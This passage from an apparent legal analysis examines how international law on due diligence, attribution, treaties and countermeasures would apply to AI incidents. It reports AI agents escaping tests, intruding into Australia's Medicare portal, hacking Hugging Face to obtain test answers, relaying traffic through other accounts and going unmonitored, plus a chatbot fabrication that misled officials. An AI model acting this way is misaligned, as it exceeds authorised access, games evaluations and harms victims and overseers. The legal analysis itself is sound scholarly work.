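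The arbitrators thought diligence should be proportionate to the risk, and they rejected Britain's plea that its own law had given it too little power to stop the ship. By that standard, a government could not excuse itself by saying it had no AI legislation. However, Britain had agreed by treaty that the arbitrators should apply a due diligence rule, though it denied that the rule had been the law in 1862. Lawyers still disagree about how far such a duty exists without a treaty.

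### Knowledge, influence and reasonable measures

In practice, due diligence requires a state to take reasonable measures when it has power over the source of a risk and knows of the risk or should anticipate it, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

Corfu Channel is the leading case on knowledge. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed the minelaying.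 The Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines. Albania could have warned the ships as they approached, but did nothing.

The Court refused to presume that a government knows about everything that happens on its territory. So if an agent running in a Virginia data centre attacks a foreign hospital, the agent's location proves little about what American officials knew. A claimant would have a better case if a government team had been monitoring the developer's tests, much as Albania's lookouts were watching the channel.

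It is less clear when a government that did not know of a risk should have known. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), a speech by a member of the International Law Commission, calls for more analysis of the phrase "ought to have known". Oyarzábal pointed out that the law has long expected a good government to be vigilant, and that better technology raises the standard for what a state should know. The UN's voluntary standard for cyberspace is less demanding. According to UNIDIR, it applies only if a state is aware of the activity or has received notice of it in good faith, and it does not require the state to monitor all activity on its networks. An AI agent's intrusion could easily fall under the "ought to have known" standard but not the UN's, if nobody told the government about it and the government could have found out by asking the developer.

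In its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment, the International Court of Justice found that the killings at Srebrenica were not Serbia's act, then asked whether Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent them. That duty requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it. How much a state must do depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. That capacity varies with factors such as the state's distance from the events and its political links with those people. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

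Serbia failed this test because it could not show that it had tried to do anything to prevent the genocide. Belgrade had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs, and its leaders could hardly have been unaware of the danger. In 1993 the Court had also ordered Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. Bosnia did not have to prove that an attempt would have succeeded, since several states acting together might have achieved what one could not. The Court also found that Serbia had breached its duty to punish genocide by not handing over the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić for trial.

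Under the judgment, a state can breach a duty to prevent because it had leverage and did not use it. Such leverage is not enough for attribution. In the Nicaragua case, the power of the United States to cut off the contras' aid did not make their abuses American acts. A government that is a developer's biggest customer and main supplier of computing power may therefore have a good defence against attribution, but the same facts increase what due diligence requires of it.

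But the Court said it was not laying down a general rule for every treaty that requires states to prevent something. It also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place. A claimant relying on a similar duty for AI might therefore have no case after a near miss.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court unanimously concluded that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. Völkerrechtsblog's *The private life of the ICJ advisory opinion on climate change* reports that the Court read the Paris Agreement as requiring due diligence over the activities of private actors too. A state that does not pass the laws needed to limit private emissions may be responsible for that failure, though the emissions themselves remain the companies' conduct.

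According to IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the Court added that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may be a wrongful act of the state. By analogy, a state that subsidised a reckless AI developer would not make the developer's conduct its own, but its decision to subsidise might itself be a breach. The analogy is limited because the opinion is not binding, the Court did not rule on any particular state's responsibility, and it had an established scientific account of the harm. AI developers and governments have no comparable consensus about how often models will escape control.

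Passing a law is also not enough if nobody enforces it. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a privately owned pulp mill, the Court held that due diligence includes enforcing rules vigilantly and exercising administrative control over private operators. But it found that Uruguay had not breached its duty to protect the river from pollution, because Argentina had not proved that Uruguay was careless.

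What counts as reasonable also depends on a state's abilities. Oyarzábal would take each state's capacity into account, while trying not to make the standard entirely relative. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, which can afford specialists to examine the models. A small country that only hosts a data centre can do much less, though it could presumably cut off an agent once another government told it about an attack.

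### Whether the duty is general

Lawyers disagree about whether due diligence is a general duty of every state or only a standard for judging compliance with particular obligations. The broad wording of Corfu Channel supports the first view. If the second is right, a state injured by an AI agent must identify an obligation, such as the duty to prevent genocide or environmental harm, before asking whether the other state tried hard enough to comply.

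The Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm would help an injured state in only some AI incidents. They require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states, but apply only to harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. If an agent disabled a foreign power station, the injured state could at least argue that the articles applied. That argument would be much harder to make if the agent copied health records.

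Governments have discussed due diligence in cyberspace for years without agreeing on its legal status. The UN norm that states should not knowingly allow the use of their territory for wrongful acts is voluntary. In 2021 the United States told a UN group of experts that it had not identified the state practice needed to establish a general due diligence obligation. The United Kingdom made a similar point about cyberspace. Australia is more favourable to the duty. Its published position is that a state which is aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and is able to stop it, should take reasonable steps to do so.

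The norm is also hard to apply to private crossings because it concerns "internationally wrongful acts". A private company generally cannot commit one, because the obligations bind states. Corfu Channel refers instead to acts contrary to other states' rights, which is more useful to a claimant because a private intrusion can arguably interfere with those rights even if the intruder has no international obligations of its own.

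Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) proposes a more radical approach in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*. He accepts that lawyers usually place due diligence among the primary rules, but argues that it could also be a secondary rule for deciding when states are responsible in connection with private conduct. He shows that the Commission considered this when drafting the ILC Articles and left it out. His proposal could help a claimant who cannot rely on a specific duty of prevention, but it is about how the law should develop.

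The International Law Commission added due diligence to its long-term programme in 2024 and to its active programme in 2025, when it appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, as special rapporteur. In a February 2026 lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she asked whether the climate opinion had made possible a general obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had limited due diligence to a standard attached to particular obligations.

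Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the concept's history and leaves its legal character open. When the Commission debated the report in July, Oyarzábal agreed that a firm position would be premature. He noted that most states that addressed the issue in the climate proceedings had associated due diligence with primary obligations. He suggested treating the duty not to cause harm as the broad foundation, the prevention principle as its application to the environment, and due diligence as the standard for judging compliance. This is a sensible way to organise the subject, but it does not settle whether the duty not to cause harm covers a break-in over a network.

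He also questioned whether due diligence should depend on territory, since cyberspace does not fit neatly within borders. This matters when a California developer's agent launches an attack from rented servers in Norway. Norway controls the territory, while the United States has far more influence over the developer. A territorial duty would fall mainly on Norway, but a duty based on influence could bind both states.

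Ridings writes on her website, on the page *International Law Commission*, that governments were to discuss her report in the General Assembly's legal committee from 26 October 2026, and that she has asked states for examples of their practice for a second report. The International Law Commission describes the final outcome as "Work in progress". A finished text is probably years away, and it would be authoritative only to the extent that states and courts accepted it.

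### Whether states must already regulate dangerous AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It starts from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. The paper treats this as a general principle of international law that applies to any existential risk, and combines it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from private actors as well as from their own officials. On this view, governments must create a legal framework that binds AI developers.

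The argument's proponents acknowledge that the risk is uncertain. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but they also say that experts have reached no consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Precaution is meant for uncertain risks, though it still requires some plausible evidence of risk. Governments would have difficulty denying that such evidence exists, because the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments recognised in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

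The legal status of the precautionary principle is less secure. Druzin and colleagues concede that its exact contours are still debated. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. In the pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help to interpret a treaty but refused to reverse the burden of proof. The Court's climate opinion strengthens the principle by treating precaution as part of due diligence, but the Court was applying environmental law. These decisions do not require extending the principle from the environment to every existential risk.

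The right to life is a better foundation because the duty to protect people from private threats is already well established. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that this duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and that a state may breach it even if nobody dies. If a duty to prevent extinction were modelled on the duty in the Genocide Convention, a state could breach it only once extinction had occurred, when nobody would be left to bring a claim.

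Courts have nevertheless been cautious about uncertain threats. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. In 2024 the court went further, finding that Switzerland had violated human rights by failing to put in place an adequate framework for limiting emissions. But it relied on the right to private and family life and on an extensive scientific record. A claimant asserting a right to protection from superintelligence would have to rely on conflicting expert warnings and forecasts.

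The human rights argument also has gaps. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty protecting the right to life, so a claimant against China would have to rely on customary law. The United States is a party but has long denied that the Covenant protects people outside its territory. That position matters less for an extinction risk, which threatens Americans too, than for an agent that endangers patients in a foreign hospital. The argument hardly helps with a crossing that threatens nobody's life, such as the Medicare intrusion.

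Even if the duty exists, it leaves governments a lot of choice. One might license large training runs, another might require independent tests, and a third might make developers pay for harm, and each could claim to have taken reasonable measures. Druzin and colleagues describe countries and companies as trapped in an arms race in which nobody can safely slow down alone. A government might use this as an excuse for doing nothing. Under the genocide judgment, however, a state cannot excuse a failure to prevent genocide by saying that its efforts alone would not have succeeded, and the same reasoning could apply here.

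The argument probably shows that a government would breach the right to life if it publicly recognised a grave risk from AI and then did nothing about it. It does not establish that any particular measure, such as a ban on training superintelligence, is already compulsory. A state injured by an AI model would usually need a stronger argument, because most governments can point to something they have done.

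### What Washington could have known about the Medicare intrusion

OpenAI's agent got into Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but the company did not find the intrusion until August, so the American government could not have had actual notice from OpenAI at the time. There is no report that officials learned of it another way. Australia would therefore have to argue that the United States should have foreseen this kind of incident.

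It would have some evidence for this. The executive order of 2 June shows that the White House was already concerned with advanced AI and cyber defence. But knowing that a model can hack when asked is different from knowing that an agent researching medical spending will break into a foreign portal by itself. The best-known examples of that behaviour became public only in July. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic's disclosures followed.

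The United States clearly had the capacity to influence its developers. On 12 June, six days before the intrusion, it had directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and Anthropic had complied. It is harder to say what reasonable measures would have prevented the intrusion. Since January, a California law had required leading developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. OpenAI also could not have reported something it had not noticed.

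A rule requiring developers to monitor their internal agents might have helped more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). But a tribunal would probably not have expected the United States to have such a rule in June, before the risk was widely known. The damage was also minor, which would weaken the claim further if the duty covers only significant harm. Australia's claim for the intrusion itself would therefore probably fail, even if a general duty of due diligence exists.

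After the July disclosures, the United States could foresee that an agent might break out of a test and attack an outside company. As far as is known, the Medicare intrusion had already ended, so American officials could no longer prevent it, but they could have asked developers to check for similar incidents and warn the victims. OpenAI did conduct such a review, but it did not tell Australia what it had found until September. If American officials had learned of the findings in August and kept quiet, Australia could have compared them to the Albanians who did not warn the British ships. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they did.

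Australia addressed its complaint to OpenAI's chief executive. Under the UN standard, a complaint to a company does not count as notice to the company's home state. The prime minister's announcement in New York on 23 September surely made Washington aware of the incident. But a government that wants to rely on due diligence later should also formally notify the other government, stating what happened, where the activity came from and what it wants that government to do.

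Several American measures followed the July breaches. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which case the attack did not prompt it. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House accord, which is not binding, according to NPR.

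California took the strongest action. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the community at large). The Associated Press reported that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky.

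The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the attorney general's office, other incidents involved government databases that held sensitive health information. This may refer to the Medicare portal, though OpenAI's review found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records there. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

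Since California's acts count as acts of the United States, the lawsuit is evidence that the United States has done something to prevent further incidents. It is also evidence that the United States knows of the risk, because Bonta warns in the complaint of attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. If an OpenAI agent shut down a foreign hospital next year, the United States could hardly argue that nobody in its public institutions had foreseen it.

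An investigation imposes no new rules, and California's suit, if it succeeds, would bind only OpenAI. None of these measures requires developers in general to monitor their agents. A tribunal would probably allow a government some months after the first breaches to investigate and legislate. It might be much less patient if a similar intrusion caused serious harm in 2027 and the United States had still done nothing more. The United States would then presumably rely on its position that there is no general duty of due diligence, which may be its best defence.

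### How a treaty could make attribution matter less

A red-line treaty could avoid many of these disputes by stating what each party must do about private developers. A private crossing could then put a party in breach without proof that officials instructed or controlled the developer. The treaty's wording would determine how much a claimant still had to prove.

| What each party promises | Is it in breach if a private developer crosses the red line? | What a claimant must prove |
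|---|---|---|
| To make the conduct illegal | Only if its law does not cover the conduct | The gap in the law |
| To take the measures needed to prevent it | Only if it did too little | Which necessary measure was missing |
| That it will not happen in its jurisdiction | Yes, however careful the state was | That the crossing happened there |
| To answer for private conduct that its officials tolerated | Only if officials knew and did not object | The officials' knowledge and acquiescence |
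| To answer for all its developers as for itself | Yes, if the same conduct by the state would be a breach | That the developer is one the treaty covers |

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best model for making the conduct illegal. Article VII requires each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory, and anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids states to do. The party must pass criminal laws and extend them to its nationals abroad. Covering nationals abroad would be useful for AI, since a developer's engineers can move to another country or run a model on servers there. A claimant could also prove a breach largely from the other state's statutes, without access to secret communications.

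Criminal law does not stop everyone, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires parties to declare certain chemical plants and accept international inspections. An AI treaty would need something similar for large data centres. Without inspections, a government could pass a strict law and never check whether developers obeyed it.

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" the development and production of biological weapons on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. In the early 1990s, while Japan was a party, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin. This did not make the cult's work an act of Japan, and no state seems to have claimed that Japan had failed to prevent it. The convention has no inspectorate that could have examined what Japan knew.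 Even a duty to prevent that looks demanding may therefore be difficult to enforce.

Under an obligation of result, a state would be responsible for a private crossing however carefully it had tried to prevent it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 comes close to imposing such an obligation, since each party undertakes not to carry out nuclear tests in the environments the treaty covers, and to prevent them at any place under its jurisdiction or control. Governments could accept this fairly easily because private companies were not testing nuclear weapons. Private companies do build advanced AI, so governments that accepted the same obligation for AI would be promising something they could not always deliver.

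Negotiators who want an obligation of result would also have to say so plainly. The law of the sea convention makes states responsible for "ensuring" that the companies they sponsor follow the rules for deep-sea mining. In 2011 the seabed chamber interpreted this as a due diligence obligation, which a state can satisfy even if a company breaks the rules. An AI treaty that required states to "ensure" that no model copies itself without permission might well receive the same interpretation.

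The last two rows of the table depend on Article 55, under which a special rule replaces the general rules on responsibility to the extent that it covers the same matter. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, covers torture inflicted with the "consent or acquiescence" of an official. The Commission thought the convention's wording was probably narrower than the general rules on attribution, so an AI treaty should not replace those rules with similar wording. It could instead add acquiescence to the existing grounds for attribution. A claimant would then have to prove only that officials knew a developer's agent was inside a foreign network and let it stay, not that they had ordered anything.

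A broader special rule would treat private conduct in a whole field as the state's. The Outer Space Treaty does this by making states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. A similar rule for AI would remove almost every dispute discussed under Articles 5 and 8, but the negotiators would have to define a "national" developer, for example by its place of incorporation, the location of its computers or the residence of the people who control it. A company with offices and data centres in several countries might satisfy several definitions.

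Courts do not readily infer special rules. In the genocide case, the International Court of Justice required states to have clearly agreed on one, and in its climate opinion it found that the climate treaties had not displaced the general law of state responsibility. To change the rules on attribution for private AI developers, a treaty would need an operative clause, not just a preamble expressing concern about them.

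Different red lines may call for different clauses. A ban on very large training runs could reasonably impose an obligation of result, because such runs need large amounts of electricity and specialised chips, which a government can monitor. An obligation of result is less suitable for a ban on agents breaking into foreign networks, since a developer can run an agent on modest hardware and may not notice the intrusion. A duty to prohibit, monitor and report would probably be fairer in that case and more likely to attract signatures.

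Most red-line proposals are not yet this detailed. Druzin and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of leading scientists, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. The statement does not specify what a state must do to prevent this. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement, but left governments to decide what form the obligations would take.

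In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published a more precise draft agreement on superintelligence. Its parties would restrict large-scale AI training within their jurisdictions, including training by private companies, and accept verification, partly by tracking the chips used. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the Outer Space Treaty. A claimant would need to show that a party had not restricted or monitored the training, but would not have to attribute the company's conduct to the government.

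The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding international treaty on AI risks, is weaker on private conduct. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking other appropriate measures. The convention also largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was internal, so even a state bound by the convention could argue that it didn't cover the incident.

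## Proving attribution and what follows from it

A state that blames another state for an AI incident must establish which system carried out the act, which company or agency ran that system, and whether that operator's conduct is attributable to a state. Each step needs different evidence. Server logs may identify a model, but thousands of customers may use it.

### The Hugging Face breach

A capable victim can reconstruct much of an attack by itself, as Hugging Face did after it was attacked in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and that the attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face worked this out from a log of more than 17,000 events.

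It could tell that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. The model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or one that anybody can download. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox, who reports and who answers* (2026), the best clue was that the attack seemed to run on a kind of software used in security research.

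Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, whose hacking skills it had been testing with reduced safeguards. It later added that the models had used accounts on four other online services during the incident, one of them as a relay for outgoing traffic. An investigator tracing that traffic back might have accused the account's owner.

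Identifying the model would not have been enough either, because customers already had access to GPT-5.6 Sol. A downloadable model would have been an even weaker lead. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack after the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests. If the attacker had also used GLM-5.2, that would not have been evidence against Z.ai, let alone China.

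Investigators can't count on those responsible to come forward. According to iDNES.cz's *AI agent pronikl do vládního portálu a získal neoprávněný přístup k souborům*, a Czech report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI disclosed several incidents long after they happened, some because it discovered them late and others because it had initially decided not to publish them. An intelligence agency running the same kind of agent would have much less reason to disclose an incident.

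OpenAI's admission settled which company ran the agents, but a state that suspected government involvement would also want to know who commissioned the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis is mostly about how the agents worked together. Nothing suggests that a government commissioned the test, but whoever did presumably did so before that week, so the analysis would be unlikely to reveal a government's role.

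### Who has to prove what

The ILC deliberately left rules of evidence out of its Articles. In court, a party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it, so the claimant has to prove attribution. Some writers would reverse this burden for cyber operations and require the state whose networks the attack came from to prove its innocence. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, finds that international law does not reverse the burden in this way.

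There is a real argument for requiring the state where an attack originated to disprove its involvement, since that state can usually find out more easily what happened. But the rule would burden countries with many data centres. The United States, for example, would have to disprove its involvement whenever a customer's AI agent attacked someone from a server in Virginia.

International law has no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues list four that tribunals have used, from evidence that suffices unless the other side rebuts it to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Bosnian Genocide case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence and applied the same standard to attribution. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness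 of the allegation.

The Court has not fixed a standard for lesser charges, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in 2003 that parties had little guidance beyond the idea that graver charges need stronger evidence. For AI, this means the worst violations may be the hardest to attribute. A state that accuses another of using a model to kill thousands of people would need stronger evidence than one that complains about copied health statistics.

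The accused state will hold much of the evidence. In Corfu Channel, the Court allowed a claimant in this position to rely more freely on inferences, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt. But it has been cautious about drawing them from a state's refusal to disclose documents. Bosnia had only a redacted version of the minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council. The Court declined to order Serbia to produce the full text and did not shift the burden of proof, noting that Bosnia had extensive material from the Yugoslavia tribunal. A state injured by an AI agent would not have a comparable body of evidence from an international tribunal.

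An attacker's choice of target is also less reliable evidence of who is behind an attack when the attacker is an AI agent. If hackers steal a foreign ministry's negotiating papers, an investigator will reasonably suspect a government that wants them. But OpenAI's agents mounted an elaborate attack on Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. A claimant would have to rule out that an agent took the ministry's papers for some equally narrow purpose.

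An injured state might secretly copy the developer's logs to get better evidence. In Corfu Channel, Britain swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and the Court condemned the operation but still relied on what it had found. The lawyers in the joint study disagree about using such evidence outside court. The Chinese members think a government should not base a public accusation on evidence it obtained illegally. The European members would let it use the evidence and answer separately for the illegal collection. The European view seems closer to existing practice, though it gives governments an incentive to break in and justify it afterward.

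Investigators also increasingly use AI to read the evidence. Hugging Face said its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. Chen and colleagues think such tools leave the standard of proof unchanged but raise questions about whether anyone can explain and verify their output. A government planning to go to court should therefore keep the raw logs so that the other side's experts can check the AI's reconstruction of events.

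### The evidence for each route

| What the claimant alleges | Useful evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency ran the model itself (Article 4) | Account, login and billing records | The agency, and the developer or cloud provider |
| The company was using public powers (Article 5) | The statute or contract, and any task order covering the act | Statutes are public; the agency and the company hold the rest |
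| The company acted on instructions or under direction or control (Article 8) | Tasking records, prompts, messages with officials, payment terms | The company and the agency |
| The state used its ownership to bring about the act (Article 8) | Share registers, board minutes, letters from the ministry that holds the shares | Company registries hold some ownership records; the company and the ministry hold the rest |
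| The state adopted the act (Article 11) | Decrees, speeches, orders to keep an agent running | Decrees and speeches are usually public; the government and the company hold the orders |

A foreign government can read the statutes and many of the share registers, but these will not be enough for most claims. The developer and the agency usually hold the decisive documents, and both may want to keep them secret.

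AI agents do offer claimants one advantage: their instructions are usually written down and may survive in the developer's logs, whereas officials can give a contractor a sensitive order orally. A prompt that names a foreign ministry as the target would be strong evidence that an intrusion into its systems was deliberate, but it would not prove that a government wanted the intrusion. To prove that, the claimant would need evidence connecting the employee who typed the prompt to an official, such as a message from a government agency that morning or an invoice for the work.

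Companies routinely delete logs, so the claimant should ask the developer early to preserve them. It can also ask the developer's home state for legal assistance, but that means asking the government it may be about to accuse. American law lets a federal judge order people in the United States to produce documents for use in an international tribunal, though the government could object that the documents contain state secrets. Domestic lawsuits, such as California's against OpenAI, may make some records public. An employee's leak may be the most likely way to expose a secret instruction.

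### Stopping the act and repairing the harm

If a claimant proves both attribution and a breach, the responsible state must stop any wrongful act that is still going on (Article 30). After an AI intrusion, this could involve finding every copy of the agent in the victim's network and giving up any stolen passwords.

Article 31 then requires full reparation for the injury "caused by" the wrongful act. The Commission put restitution first, so the state must restore the earlier situation unless that is impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. A state can return deleted files if it has a copy. It can delete stolen records, but it cannot undo what its analysts learned from them, so it may also have to pay compensation or apologise. For an intrusion as minor as the one into the Medicare portal, an apology might be most of what the state owed.

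The Court strictly limits which expenses a state can recover for a wrongful act. In 2018 it awarded Costa Rica about 379,000 dollars for Nicaragua's unlawful activities in a border wetland, including some of the cost of monitoring the area. It explained that a state generally cannot recover its officials' regular salaries. By that reasoning, a government could claim the fees of an outside forensic firm after an AI intrusion, but generally not the normal wages of its own technicians.

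The claimant also has to prove that the breach caused the harm. In the Commission's view, it is not enough to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, because some consequences are too remote. Tribunals have asked whether the harm was direct or foreseeable, and recovery may extend to more remote consequences when the harm was deliberate. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the cost of restoring them is clearly recoverable, but lost sales at the café across the street probably aren't.

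When an AI system does something nobody planned, most arguments will be about foreseeability. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity, argues that a state which deploys such a system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should answer for harm from its predictable behaviour. He would include harm caused when an adversary exploits well-known weaknesses, for example by feeding the system corrupted data. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain. He writes mainly about the use of force, but his reasoning also applies to reparation.

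Causation matters even more if the claimant relies only on the home state's failure to prevent the harm. The Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide but refused to award Bosnia compensation. Bosnia had established the breach without proving that Serbia could have stopped the killings, but it could not get compensation for the deaths without showing with sufficient certainty that Serbia's efforts would have averted the genocide.

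A state that blames another for not regulating its AI developers could similarly win a declaration but no compensation. To be compensated, it would have to show that the missing rule would have stopped the particular intrusion, which is hard when even the developers could not predict what their systems would do. If the intrusion is attributable to the respondent state, the claimant avoids this problem, because the harm follows directly from that state's own act. Attribution is therefore worth proving even where a breach of the duty to prevent harm would be easier to establish.

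### Countermeasures

An injured state can sometimes respond without going to court by taking countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise breach its obligations to the responsible state, such as suspending a trade agreement. Merely unfriendly acts, such as withdrawing voluntary aid, are already lawful, so they require no proof of attribution.

Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They are meant to make the other state stop the breach and repair the harm, not to punish it. The injured state must first demand both and offer to negotiate, although Article 52 allows it to take urgent measures to protect its rights before negotiations.

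In the most cited example, France stopped Pan Am in 1978 from flying to Paris with a change to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States prepared to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles in response. Arbitrators later found that the American measure was not clearly disproportionate, even though the two routes differed in value. A response in the same field as the breach is easier to defend, so a state injured by an AI intrusion might suspend cooperation on computer networks rather than fishing rights.

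A state may take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. Suppose an AI agent run by a private developer in California is attacking a hospital network abroad, and the hospital's government breaks into the developer's servers to shut the agent down. The break-in may violate American sovereignty, and the government can justify it as a countermeasure only if the attack is attributable to the United States or the United States failed in its own duty to prevent it. Otherwise the government would have to plead necessity under Article 25, which excuses a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. Necessity does not require proof of attribution, but tribunals accept the plea only in exceptional cases.

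If an AI treaty protects a common interest of its parties, Article 48 allows even a party that suffered no damage to demand that a breach stop. The Commission left open the controversial question of whether such a party may also take countermeasures. Negotiators who want parties to enforce a red line collectively should therefore provide for collective enforcement in the treaty.

### The risk of a mistaken attribution

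A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it has accused the wrong state, its response is itself a wrongful act, even if the mistake was honest. No fixed standard of proof applies outside court, but Chen and colleagues report a prevailing view that a government needs more evidence for a more severe response.

The United States ran into this difficulty in a dispute with Iran. In April 1988 a mine badly damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and four days later American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms. The mine was of a type that Iran had laid, and the serial numbers of other mines nearby matched Iranian stock. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and it did not accept that the American attacks were self-defence. Iran still received no compensation, because the Court found that the attacks had not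 infringed the freedom of commerce protected by the treaty on which Iran relied.

AI agents make such mistakes more likely. Cory Alpert writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that if a Russian or Chinese entity had been behind the Medicare intrusion, Australia would "rightfully" have assumed a deliberate political choice. That assumption would be a poor basis for countermeasures, because Chinese developers' agents could stray from their tasks just as American ones have. It may still describe how governments think. Alpert himself warns that leaders may read an accident as an attack, and that in a crisis they may have only minutes to decide.

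He also writes that in September 2026 American forces were preparing to intercept a Chinese ship they believed was carrying nuclear weapon components when officials discovered that the intelligence came from something a chatbot had made up. A government that relies on AI to identify its attackers could make the same mistake about a network intrusion, where there is less to search than on a ship.

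### Finding a court

An international court can hear a case between states only if both have consented. A minority of UN members accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance for most disputes. The United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its general acceptance, after the Court had decided to hear Nicaragua's case against it. China has no such acceptance in force either. Australia does, but it still could not sue the United States there over an AI agent without American consent.

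A state can also consent by treaty to jurisdiction over particular disputes, as Yugoslavia had in the Genocide Convention. A red-line treaty could contain a similar clause, which would probably help an injured state more than a looser test of control would. But a judgment does not guarantee payment. Nicaragua won in 1986, but the United States refused to take part in the compensation proceedings, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991 after a change of government.

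Hugging Face could sue OpenAI in an American court without proving that any state was involved. But Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face would still have to show that somebody at OpenAI had been negligent, and that OpenAI holds much of the evidence.

### Why governments blame more often than they sue

Governments often publicly accuse one another of hacking, but these statements are seldom legal claims. In February 2018 the United States and the United Kingdom blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, malicious software that had spread from Ukraine the year before. The White House said it had caused billions of dollars in damage, but no government took Russia to an international court over it. In 2022 Albania accused Iran of a cyber attack on its government systems and cut diplomatic relations, which any state may do without proving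 a breach of international law.

The European Union's 2019 decision creating sanctions for cyber attacks expressly distinguishes sanctions on individuals and organisations from attributing responsibility to a state. American prosecutors have also charged individual hackers, including a North Korean programmer in 2018. Such charges require no finding under the ILC Articles.

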